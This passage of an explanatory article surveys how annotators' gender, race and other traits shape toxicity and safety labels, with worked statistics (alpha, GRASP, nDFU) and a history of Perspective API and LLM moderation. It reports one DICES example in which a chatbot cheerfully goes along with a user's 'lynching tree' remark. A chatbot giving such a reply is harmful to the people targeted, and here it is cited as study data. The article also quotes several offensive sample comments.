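# How demographic groups differ over what is respectful, emotionally appropriate or toxic, and what this means for automated moderation

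## How does a human judgement about a post become an automated decision?

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a website or social network stay visible, which carry a warning and which come down. Software now does much of this work, largely by imitating judgements that people made earlier about other posts. Those people often disagreed. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens describe research that links part of the disagreement to gender, race, age and political orientation, but they warn that a person's group does not reliably predict that person's judgement.

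A widely used classifier (a model that sorts or scores texts) rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a comment that scores near 0.5. The commenter is sick of hearing that one American political party must be good because the other is bad, observes that "the enemy of your enemy can still be your enemy", and ends with the hashtag #BothPartiesSuck. Some readers will see this as ordinary exasperation and others as a vulgar sneer at everyone who votes. In the paper's pilot study, 200 people rated 800 comments, with five people rating each. Agreement was 90% for comments with the lowest scores and 65% for those between 0.5 and 0.6. The main survey, of 17,280 people in the United States, found some disagreement over 85% of 107,620 comments. The share for everyday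 comments is probably lower, because the survey deliberately oversampled the contested middle of the scale.

### Toxic, offensive, hateful, disrespectful

Some of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Hate speech, the narrowest of the common terms, targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Toxicity covers rude or unreasonable language in general. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often use toxicity scores as if they measured hate speech. Offensive language usually includes insults, threats and swearing, even swearing aimed at nobody.

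Researchers disagree about how terms such as "toxic" and "offensive" relate. In *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023) compared 23 papers and found that one team treats toxicity as a kind of offensive speech, while another does the reverse. Lay readers don't separate the terms clearly either. When Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic", insults were the most common answer for all three words. "Toxic" drew the widest range of answers, including comments that are off-topic or unconstructive, but each version of the question had fewer than 80 usable replies, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

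Disrespect, a failure to show people the regard they are due, is usually treated as part of toxicity rather than as a separate category. The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's page *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Goyal and Kivlichan (2022) and the organisers of several research competitions use nearly the same definition. Groups with different ideas of respect will therefore apply it differently even when they follow it faithfully. The second half is also open to different readings, because it does not specify who might leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that hostile content drives some readers away and draws others in, and conclude that the definition treats a reaction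 that varies by reader as a property of the text.

Emotional inappropriateness, meaning an emotion that is wrong for the occasion or too strong for it, is the concept that existing definitions and tools cover least. In the papers that Pachinger and colleagues collected, emotion appears by name only in a definition of incivility, a term from communication research. A German competition came close to covering it by counting sarcasm and shouting in capital letters as toxic. Jigsaw's developer documentation, which ModsysML's *Google* page reproduces, describes Perspective's attributes as "emotional concepts", but they are attributes such as insult, threat and profanity, and none of them measures whether an emotion is appropriate.

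### Guidelines and annotators

Building a classifier begins with a written guideline that tells annotators what to look for, and small choices in its wording matter. Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both rude or disrespectful and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme required only one of these conditions. An annotator who found a comment rude but didn't think it would drive anyone away could still mark it toxic, and the model learned from that label.

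Annotators then apply the guideline to thousands or millions of texts. For Perspective, between three and ten crowdworkers judged each comment, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). Kumar and colleagues had ten people rate each of 200 comments and checked how many ratings it took for the running average to come within 10% of the final one. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments and five for 78%. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) had 1,983 posts from a Jigsaw dataset relabelled and concluded that five annotations per post capture the meaningful patterns of disagreement.

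Both results apply only to the people in the pool. Five ratings give a fair estimate of the pool's average view, but adding more raters of the same sort doesn't capture the views of a group the pool leaves out. Outsiders cannot check which groups are missing from Perspective's pool because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were.

### Three votes to two

Training a model on several labels for one post is awkward, so most projects merge them. Training labels usually come from a majority vote, according to *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022), which has a co-author at Twitter.

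Suppose five annotators read a post that mocks the way immigrants speak. Three mark it not toxic, and two, both immigrants, mark it toxic. A majority vote reduces these judgements to a single label, "not toxic", which the engineers who receive the dataset treat as correct. They cannot tell this post apart from one that all five annotators found harmless.

A classifier learns by adjusting its scores to minimise a penalty. For Perspective, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, used a standard penalty called cross-entropy. For a label *y* and a score *p*, it equals −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is smallest when *p* = *y*. Training on the majority label therefore moves the score for the immigrant post towards 0. Developers usually label the test set by the same majority vote, so a classifier that always matches the majority label gets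 a perfect test result.

An alternative is to use the proportion of raters as the label. Jigsaw did this for Perspective, so a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic was labelled 0.6. The mocking post would get 0.4. This label shows how many raters dissented but not who they were, because two unconnected people in a bad mood would also produce 0.4. The choice of rule can also change what happens to a post. If three of the five raters had found the post toxic instead of two, a model that reproduced its labels perfectly would score it 1 under majority voting and 0.6 under proportions. A site that rejects anything scoring above 0.8 would then reject the post under the first rule and publish it under the second.

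How often a minority is outvoted depends on its share of the annotators. Suppose every member of a group finds a post toxic and nobody else does. If the group makes up a fifth of all annotators and panels of five are chosen at random, its members will form a majority on about 6% of panels. If it makes up two fifths, they will form a majority on about 32%.

Majority voting is useful because it removes many of the mistakes people make when they misread, get tired or click carelessly. But it also removes considered minority views, and distinguishing these from mistakes requires individual labels and the agreement statistics that researchers compute from them. In the overview of its fourth public competition, Jigsaw wrote that it had used majority votes to work around people's different bars for toxicity, and that researchers had rightly objected that this "discards meaningful information". Jigsaw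 has also released individual labels from almost 9,000 raters, as VentureBeat reported in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

### From label to action

Engineers then use the labels to train the model. Lees and colleagues trained the 2022 version of Perspective on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. Where a language had too little forum text, Jigsaw translated English comments by machine and kept the labels. A judgement about an English sentence thus became the correct answer for its translation into, say, Polish or Korean, whether or not any speaker of that language agreed with it.

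The trained model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this score expresses the model's confidence on an artificial mixture of half toxic and half non-toxic comments, and corresponds neither to how severe a comment is nor to how many people would object. The developer documentation had encouraged people to read the score as a share of people, explaining 0.9 as nine out of ten people considering the comment toxic. Kumar and colleagues' survey data support Hartmann and colleagues, since only half of the participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic.

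Someone must then choose the threshold score above which the system acts. Jigsaw's advice depended on the use. A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review, while a publisher with a large team might focus on comments between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's predictions are uncertain. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment software, warns users and rejects comments that score above 0.8, unless the site's owner changes that default.

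A site can reject a comment, ask the writer to reconsider, send the comment to a human moderator, or let readers filter comments by score. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation, arguing that every model makes mistakes and people have to be able to correct them.

### Perspective API and its closure

Much of the research on this subject tests Perspective or relies on it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study the service. It launched in 2017, and its users have included the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the comment service Disqus. Jigsaw reports in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that Perspective has over 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day, and that the Times was able to triple the number of articles open to comments. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 Jigsaw figure of 500 million requests a day at peak.

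Jigsaw confirms in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is retiring Perspective. The service will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. It gives falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason, and it set February 2026 as the cut-off for new requests. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for people who run forums on the Discourse software, recommends general language models as a replacement.

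Perspective's influence will outlast the service. Developers have used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data and then to grade the finished models, so its crowdworkers' votes affect systems that never call the service. Older studies will be hard to repeat, and already were because Jigsaw retrained the model without notice. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets to preserve at least one fixed record.

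### Models that apply a written policy

Language models are now taking over this work, and they change the process. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how a moderation team puts its written rules directly into the model's instructions instead of training a model on annotated examples. To change a rule, the team edits the text. The written guideline therefore matters much more than it did in the older process, while the platform can skip collecting labels, merging them and training a new classifier for each rule.

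Moderation with large language models still uses a score and a threshold. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives a task instruction, a policy and the content, and returns a probability that the content breaks the policy. The system compares that probability with a threshold, much as a newspaper did with a Perspective score. One advantage over Perspective is that the model can use context. The example prompt includes the account's name, biography and stated country, whereas Perspective scored a text without any information about its writer or recipient.

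These models can be small. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) present one that runs on a single consumer graphics card and equalled or beat far bigger models across seven kinds of harm. They describe the approach as "turning an ML task into a policy writing task".

A policy against "disrespectful" posts leaves open what disrespect is. The model uses whatever meaning it learned in training if the policy's author doesn't define the term, but if the author does, one person or team decides what five annotators used to vote on. Hartmann and colleagues observe that such models leave the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt. A platform still needs people to label test cases to check whether the model applies the policy well, and they may split three to two again.

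### Automated moderation in 2026

Automated moderation is now routine on large platforms, and York and McSherry (2026) call it "the new norm" in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In 2020, when platforms sent moderators home during the pandemic and relied on software, EFF argued that this reliance should be temporary. EFF says automation has spared human moderators some horrific material, but has also led to wrongful removals and the suppression of legitimate LGBTQ content.

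Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI did 50% of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The 90% in that title comes from a Financial Times report, which The News International summarised in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). It is a target for the review workload in certain content formats, not all moderation at Meta. By late November, some Meta employees were complaining of wrongful removals by the AI, as Dobler (2026) reported in *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor*.

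Meta writes the rules and sets the thresholds for all its users. On a decentralised platform, such as Mastodon or Bluesky, many independent parties run the servers or services of a single network over a shared protocol. Each can make some of its own moderation decisions, so a post may be hidden from some users and shown to others.

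## How can disagreement between groups be told from noise?

In the earlier example, the two immigrants among the five annotators were the only ones who marked a post mocking immigrants' speech as toxic. Their experience may explain the split, but it could also be chance. If two annotators had objected for reasons unrelated to being immigrants, they would still be the two immigrants one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two people from five. A dataset of 100,000 posts could contain thousands of such splits by chance.

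Individual annotators add noise by answering inconsistently. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with the same views would therefore still disagree fairly often.

Filtering out careless annotators reduces noise, but it can also remove real dissent. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had unusually large panels judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In DICES-350, the smaller of their two datasets, they dropped 19 of 123 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both datasets together and also treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other annotators as a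 warning sign. They checked each suspect by hand before excluding anyone. This check matters because the only annotator from a small group with a distinctive view would also disagree with the others unusually often.

Many statistical models of annotator reliability assume that each text has one true label and estimate how often each annotator misses it, so an annotator who consistently disagrees with the others looks careless. Xu and Jurgens describe a newer model, NUTMEG, that infers a separate label for each demographic group, though the researcher still has to choose the groups.

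### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far a set of annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, which for simple categories is the share of annotator pairs who gave a text different labels. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if annotators had used each label just as often but assigned the labels to texts at random. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

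Correcting for chance lowers alpha sharply when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators label 100 comments and disagree on ten. If each marks 50 comments as toxic, chance disagreement is about 0.5 and alpha is 0.80. If each marks only ten as toxic, chance disagreement is about 0.18 and alpha is about 0.45. Toxic comments are rare on most sites, so a low alpha doesn't by itself mean that people hold opposing views.

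Alpha also doesn't depend on who disagreed with whom. A five-to-five split among ten annotators adds the same amount to *D*ₒ whether it divides women from men or follows no pattern. Researchers can calculate alpha separately for women and for men, but two high values would not show whether the women agree with the men.

### GRASP: agreement within and across groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, fill that gap by calculating agreement twice. In-group cohesion, *C*ᵢₙ, is the agreement among a group's own members, for which they mainly use alpha. Cross-group cohesion, *C*ₓ, is a version of alpha that compares only pairs with one person inside the group and one outside it. Dividing the first by the second gives the group association index:

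GAI = *C*ᵢₙ / *C*ₓ

An index near 1 means that a group's members agree with outsiders about as much as with each other. A higher index means they agree more with each other, and a lower one means they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group combines people with quite different views. In DICES-350, White men had an in-group cohesion of 0.218 and a cross-group cohesion of 0.173, for an index of 1.26. The index for Asian women was 0.54.

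GRASP uses a permutation test to check whether such a number could be due to chance. The program keeps the ratings fixed, shuffles the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme as the real one. Each annotator's ratings stay together, so the test doesn't treat hundreds of ratings from one very strict person as independent judgements.

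In one conversation, a person told a chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree" and it cheerfully promised to wait. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of 25 White annotators and 70% of 23 Black annotators called the exchange unsafe. If race labels were shuffled among those 48 people, a gap at least this wide would appear about 2.5% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of a real difference for one conversation chosen in advance. But among 350 conversations with similar numbers of White and Black annotators, around nine would show such a gap by chance, and a researcher looking for a striking example would find them.

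Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore report their results both with and without a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. In their main analysis of DICES-350, only Latina women's agreement with outsiders and the index for White men remained significant after the correction.

Another weakness of GRASP is that its index is a ratio, so it can be large when both of its parts are small. In D3, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, annotators over 50 from the Chinese cultural sphere had an index of 2.23. They agreed little with each other (their in-group alpha was 0.137), but the index was high because their agreement with everyone else was even lower, at 0.061.

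The index also doesn't show which group was stricter, so the labels themselves have to be checked. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. The index doesn't explain why groups disagree either. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that a real difference in perspective and a badly trained group of annotators could look alike. Results also depend on the measure of agreement. Alpha was around 0.2 in DICES-350, while measures based on the most popular answer or the overall spread of answers showed much higher agreement.

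### Regression: the text, the annotator and the group

Regression asks a more direct question: does membership of a group shift a person's ratings up or down? A mixed-effects model divides each rating into parts. For annotator *i* and text *j*, a simple version is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *t*ⱼ + *βx*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is a baseline, *a*ᵢ is how strict annotator *i* is compared with others, and *t*ⱼ is how bad people in general find text *j*. The value of *x*ᵢ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so *β* is the average difference between the group's ratings and everyone else's. The last term, *ε*ᵢⱼ, is whatever is left over.

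Without the annotator term, a regression treats every rating as independent evidence, even when many come from the same person. After quality checks, DICES-350 has 23 Black annotators who each rated 350 conversations, so ordinary regression would treat the ratings of 23 people as 8,050 independent pieces of evidence about Black annotators. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a similar mistake when researchers use human ratings to compare two AI models. With 5,000 DICES ratings, a test that ignored who gave each rating produced a p-value of 0.019. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.) A test that took the annotators into account produced 0.045, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

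Homan and colleagues fitted such models to all 1,340 DICES conversations. A model with terms for annotators and conversations, but no demographics, had an R² of 0.588, where 1 would mean that it accounted for all the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 0.604, so annotators' groups explained little beyond how strict each annotator was.

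In the same table, the demographic and phase terms on their own had an R² of 0.281. This is not the share of variation explained by demography alone, because it includes differences between phases, which were the largest of all. The later phase used different conversations, and experts had judged a higher share of them unsafe. Group information may still be useful for predicting the ratings of a new annotator whose strictness nobody has measured.

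The coefficient *β* can miss disagreement because it is a single average across all texts. If a group is stricter than others about racist jokes but more lenient about swearing, the two differences can cancel, leaving *β* near zero even if the group disagrees with everyone else on almost every post. A researcher can let *β* vary from text to text, but estimating the extra coefficients requires far more ratings.

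Even a real group difference may predict individual opinions poorly. The lynching-tree exchange was picked for its racial gap. Yet guessing that every Black annotator would find it unsafe, and that every White annotator would think the opposite, would be right for only 32 of the 48 people. Inferring an individual's opinion from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

### Bayesian models for intersecting traits

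People belong to several groups at once, and the combined effect isn't always the sum of the separate effects. Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race or gender alone. When they let the effect of gender vary by race, South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. A model with one fixed effect for being Asian and another for being a woman could not have shown this difference.

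Homan and colleagues used Bayesian multilevel models. A Bayesian model starts with a rough assumption about how large each effect might be and updates it with the data, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. From this range, they calculated the probability that an effect goes in a given direction, that it is big enough to matter, and that it is large. The multilevel structure assumes that annotators' levels of strictness come from a shared distribution, which pulls extreme estimates for people with few ratings toward the average.

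None of this can make up for having too few annotators from a group. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous annotators with no education beyond high school were "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White annotators to report unsafe content. The 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data were consistent with anything from slightly less likely to almost sixteen times as likely. The study had only ten Indigenous annotators across all education levels, and the category combined peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans.

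Each additional trait makes the groups smaller. Aroyo and colleagues planned DICES-350 around twelve combinations of race and age, with about ten people in each, but only two White millennials remained after quality checks. Intersectional models are also slow to fit. The largest took days on a single processor, and the fitting often failed to converge. These models predicted ratings about as well as the simpler ones, but they are useful for showing which combinations of traits to investigate next.

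### Polarised ratings and nDFU

The methods so far only work if the groups are known in advance. A polarisation measure starts with the ratings instead and shows whether they cluster around one point or several.

Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, use a measure called normalised distance from unimodality, or nDFU. Suppose annotators rate a post on a scale from 1 to *K*, and *f*ᵢ is the share who choose rating *i*. Call the most popular rating *m*. If opinion has a single peak, the shares never rise as one moves away from *m* in either direction. nDFU looks for the largest rise that breaks this rule:

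- for ratings above *m*, *d*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ₋₁
- for ratings below *m*, *d*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ₊₁
- at *m* itself, *d*ᵢ = 0

nDFU = max(*d*ᵢ) / *f*ₘ

Dividing by the height of the main peak keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose ten annotators from group A and ten from group B rate a post's toxicity from 1 (civil) to 5 (very toxic).

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
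| Group B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of all 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The mean rating is 3, which nobody chose. Ratings 1 and 5 tie for most popular, so either can serve as *m*. Starting from rating 1, the shares fall to 0.20 at rating 2 and 0 at rating 3, then rise to 0.20 at rating 4 and 0.30 at rating 5. The largest rise between adjacent ratings is 0.20, so nDFU is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Within group A, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and never rise away from the peak, so nDFU is 0. It is also 0 within group B. The ratings are polarised overall but not within either group, as expected if group membership accounts for the split.

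In a test with 15 distributions of opinion, nDFU had a correlation of 0.90 with the average judgement of 60 polarisation researchers, but it can still mislead. Only the largest single step counts, so the worked example scores 0.67 even though its two peaks are equally tall. The example would score 1 if all of group A had chosen 1 and all of group B had chosen 5. According to apunim's *Module Documentation*, the manual for a software library that calculates the measure, a flat distribution scores 0. Twenty annotators spread evenly over all five ratings would therefore seem as free of polarisation as twenty who all agreed.

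Small panels cause more trouble. If four annotators rate a post 1 and the fifth clicks 5 by mistake, nDFU is 0.25.

### Attributing polarisation to groups

In the worked example, nDFU fell to exactly 0 inside both groups. Real data are rarely so neat. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, therefore propose a score, apunim, that measures how far a group departs from chance. For each polarised text, their program divides the annotators at random into sets of the same sizes as the real groups, and calculates the average nDFU within those sets. It then calculates nDFU within the real group. Averaging both figures over all the polarised texts gives *P*ᵣₐₙ and *P*ₒᵦₛ, and

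apunim = (*P*ₒᵦₛ − *P*ᵣₐₙ) / (1 − *P*ᵣₐₙ)

A score near 0 means that the group is about as divided as a random selection of annotators.

Opposite effects can cancel when researchers pool ratings from different comments before measuring disagreement. Suppose group A rates one comment 1 and another 5, while group B does the reverse. The groups disagree completely on each comment, although members of each group agree with one another. When the ratings are pooled, each group has half its ratings at 1 and half at 5, the same as the whole pool, so the group difference disappears. Apunim avoids this by measuring polarisation for each comment before averaging. A regression with a single group coefficient would also miss the difference.

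The meaning of the score's sign is less clear. Under the formula, a group whose members agree with each other gets a negative score, because *P*ₒᵦₛ is small. But Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret negative scores as a sign that a group is divided internally, and positive ones as a sign that it disagrees with others. The library's own *Usage Examples* support the formula, since two groups at opposite ends of the scale, each in close internal agreement, score −1.35 and −1.78. Both values also fall outside the range of −1 to 1 that the paper gives. It is therefore safer to rely on whether a group differed from chance than on the direction of the difference. Conclusions that depend on the sign, such as the paper's claim that religious annotators agree among themselves but differ from others, remain in doubt.

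Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied the score to the two DICES datasets, the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, and a smaller set of toxicity ratings by Maarten Sap and colleagues. The DICES panel sizes below come from Aroyo and colleagues. Where two lists of results in the polarisation paper disagree, the table includes only groups with significant results in both.

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Groups that differed from chance |
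|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123, or 104 after quality checks | Black and Asian annotators |
| DICES-990 | 60 to 70 | Black, Latino and White annotators; men; women; Generation Z; people with no education beyond high school |
| Kumar and colleagues | about 5 | Black, transgender and bisexual annotators; people without children; people to whom religion is unimportant; people who think toxicity is never a problem |
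| Sap and colleagues | 5 to 6 | Men; women |

Race or ethnicity was the most consistent trait, mattering in three of the four datasets. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also call gender a consistent cause of polarisation, but it differed from chance in only two datasets, and none of these comparisons can establish a cause. Most of the scores were small, such as those in DICES-350 (−0.043 and 0.066). In the Kumar data, the highest score by far, 0.53, was for transgender annotators and was based on 31 annotations. The next highest, for people who think toxicity is never a problem, was based on 92. Small samples tend to produce extreme scores by chance.

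On DICES-350, Latino annotators were the only racial or ethnic group with a significant result on GRASP's index, while apunim picked out Black and Asian annotators. The two methods measure different things and were applied to different sets of annotators, since Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos kept the 19 annotators whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. It is fairly safe to say that race matters in this dataset, but which racial group stands apart depends on the method.

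Much of the polarisation may be unrelated to any recorded trait. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report that most texts show some polarisation that no grouping of the annotators could explain, and suggest that the task, its instructions or chance may be responsible. This pattern appeared in the Kumar and Sap datasets, which have only five or six annotators per text, but not in DICES. Stray ratings could therefore account for much of it.

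### How many annotators are needed?

Most annotation projects use three to five people per text, according to Aroyo and colleagues. Five can be enough to estimate the average rating in a pool of annotators, but it takes more to detect that ratings cluster around two different values and to find out who is in each cluster.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos drew random panels of different sizes, starting with three annotators, and checked how much their estimates of polarisation varied. The estimates became steadier as panels grew, but improved little beyond about 20 people, and some variation remained however many people they added. They conclude that 20 annotators per text are enough. Their evidence on larger panels comes entirely from DICES, the only dataset they knew of with so many ratings per item, and they say they cannot tell whether the figure holds for other datasets.

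Pavlopoulos and Likas had earlier argued that nDFU works with ten or fewer annotations. Their test doesn't support this, because it varied the number of experts who judged a fixed set of distributions, not the number of ratings in each distribution.

The right number of annotators per item also depends on what a researcher wants to know. Pandita and colleagues made one simulated model slightly worse than another by randomly changing 30% of its responses, then looked for the smallest set of human ratings that could reveal the difference. When they compared full distributions of ratings using mean absolute error, 40 to 100 annotators per conversation worked best on DICES and 9 to 20 per comment on the Kumar data. When they compared only the most popular label on the Kumar data, one annotator per comment was best, because the same number of ratings then covered more comments.

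None of these figures guarantees enough people from a particular group. If a group makes up a tenth of the annotators, a random panel of 20 will include two of its members on average, and a panel of five will usually include none. Two ratings are too few to show whether a group's members agree with each other. Getting 20 members by random recruitment would take about 200 annotators per text, so a study of small groups has to recruit their members deliberately.

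## Do groups within one country disagree about what is toxic?

Nearly all the research on this question comes from the United States. Groups there clearly disagree about some posts, but their average ratings are usually close, and studies often contradict each other about which group is stricter.

### Black and LGBTQ annotators

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) deliberately recruited members of small demographic groups. A contractor assembled three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 reader comments on news articles. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

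The table gives the results as odds ratios, which are each pool's odds of applying a label divided by the control pool's odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70. A ratio above 1 means the pool was more likely than the control pool to apply the label.

| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
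| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 10% of comments toxic, a ratio of 1.04 would put the LGBTQ pool at 10.4%. The African American pool was more likely than the control pool to label comments as threats and less likely to label them as insults, but did not differ clearly on toxicity. The figures are also less certain than they look because the regression did not account for how strict each annotator was, so a few severe people in one pool could have produced a small gap.

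Disagreement over individual comments was much wider. On about one comment in eight, the average rating in the LGBTQ or African American pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Panels of five will sometimes differ that much by chance. If ratings within each pool had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, groups with identical views would still show such a gap on more than 5% of comments. But 71% of the comments with these wide gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages were the same.

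Each group called some comments toxic that another group did not. One reader wrote sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control annotators called this toxic, but none of the African American annotators did. Another reader pointed out that a news story had left out that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All the African American annotators called this toxic, but none of the control annotators did. Every LGBTQ annotator objected to a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, but no control annotator did. Four of the five control annotators objected to a sarcastic remark about Christians who love every neighbour except the gay one, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did.

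In these examples, the control annotators objected to sarcasm about prejudice, while members of the group objected to the prejudice itself. Goyal and colleagues picked the examples from the 100 comments with the widest gaps, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. They do show that the two sets of annotators can differ in opposite directions, and that these differences cancel out in an average.

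LGBTQ+ annotators stood out more in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Each participant, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and any rating of "moderately toxic" or higher counted as toxic. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. If 30% of other participants called a comment toxic, about 41% of LGBTQ+ participants would. The survey had more than 17,000 participants, so a few unusually strict people are unlikely to explain the gap.

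The ratio for racial and ethnic minorities was only 1.13, which would raise 30% to about 33%. But this category combined all minorities, whose views may differ. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, looked at several groups separately. For their dataset, POPQUORN, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Their sample of raters matched the US population by sex, age and race, and they favoured borderline cases when selecting comments. On average, Black annotators rated comments 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic annotators, who gave the lowest ratings.

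These racial gaps are much less certain than the original analysis suggested. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated that analysis in *Who and What?*, changing only the model's baseline, which they estimated separately for each annotator. The estimates barely moved, but none of the demographic differences remained statistically significant. The gap between Black and Asian annotators, for example, went from 0.18 points with a standard error of 0.04 to 0.19 points with a standard error of 0.16. The original model had treated 13,036 ratings as independent, though they came from 262 people. Only 65 of those people were not White, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). POPQUORN is too small to show whether the racial gaps are real. With the larger standard error, Black annotators' ratings could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 points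 lower than Asian annotators' to 0.50 points higher.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the scores the comments had received in an earlier project. The correlation with the earlier scores was 0.66 for White annotators' averages and around 0.4 for those of Black and Asian annotators. They inferred that mostly White people had done the earlier labelling, but small samples could also produce this pattern. Each comment had about nine ratings, so a minority group's "average" was often one person's rating, and averages from so few people are noisy, which lowers their correlation with any other scores.

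The conversations in the DICES datasets came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unacceptable. Annotators answered a list of questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe. The racial gap over the lynching-tree exchange did not extend to the data as a whole. In a model by Homan and colleagues that did not combine demographic traits, Black annotators' odds of reporting a problem were 1.14 times those of White annotators, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.70.

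In the same model, South Asian annotators were far stricter than White ones (a ratio of 3.08), and East Asian annotators were more lenient (0.53). The South Asian figure may partly reflect a difference between countries. According to Aroyo and colleagues, 93 of the 173 people who rated the larger DICES dataset lived in India. The model had no term for country, so a difference between Indians and Americans could appear as an ethnic one.

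### Missed harm and amplified harm

Members of a group and outsiders may disagree more about posts that concern the group than about posts in general. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied this in *ModelCitizens* with 6,822 posts about eight target groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three annotators from the target group (the ingroup) and three from outside it (the outgroup) rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic, offensive or harmful it was to that group. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

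The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement:

- **Missed harm:** outgroup annotators see no harm in a post that ingroup annotators consider harmful.
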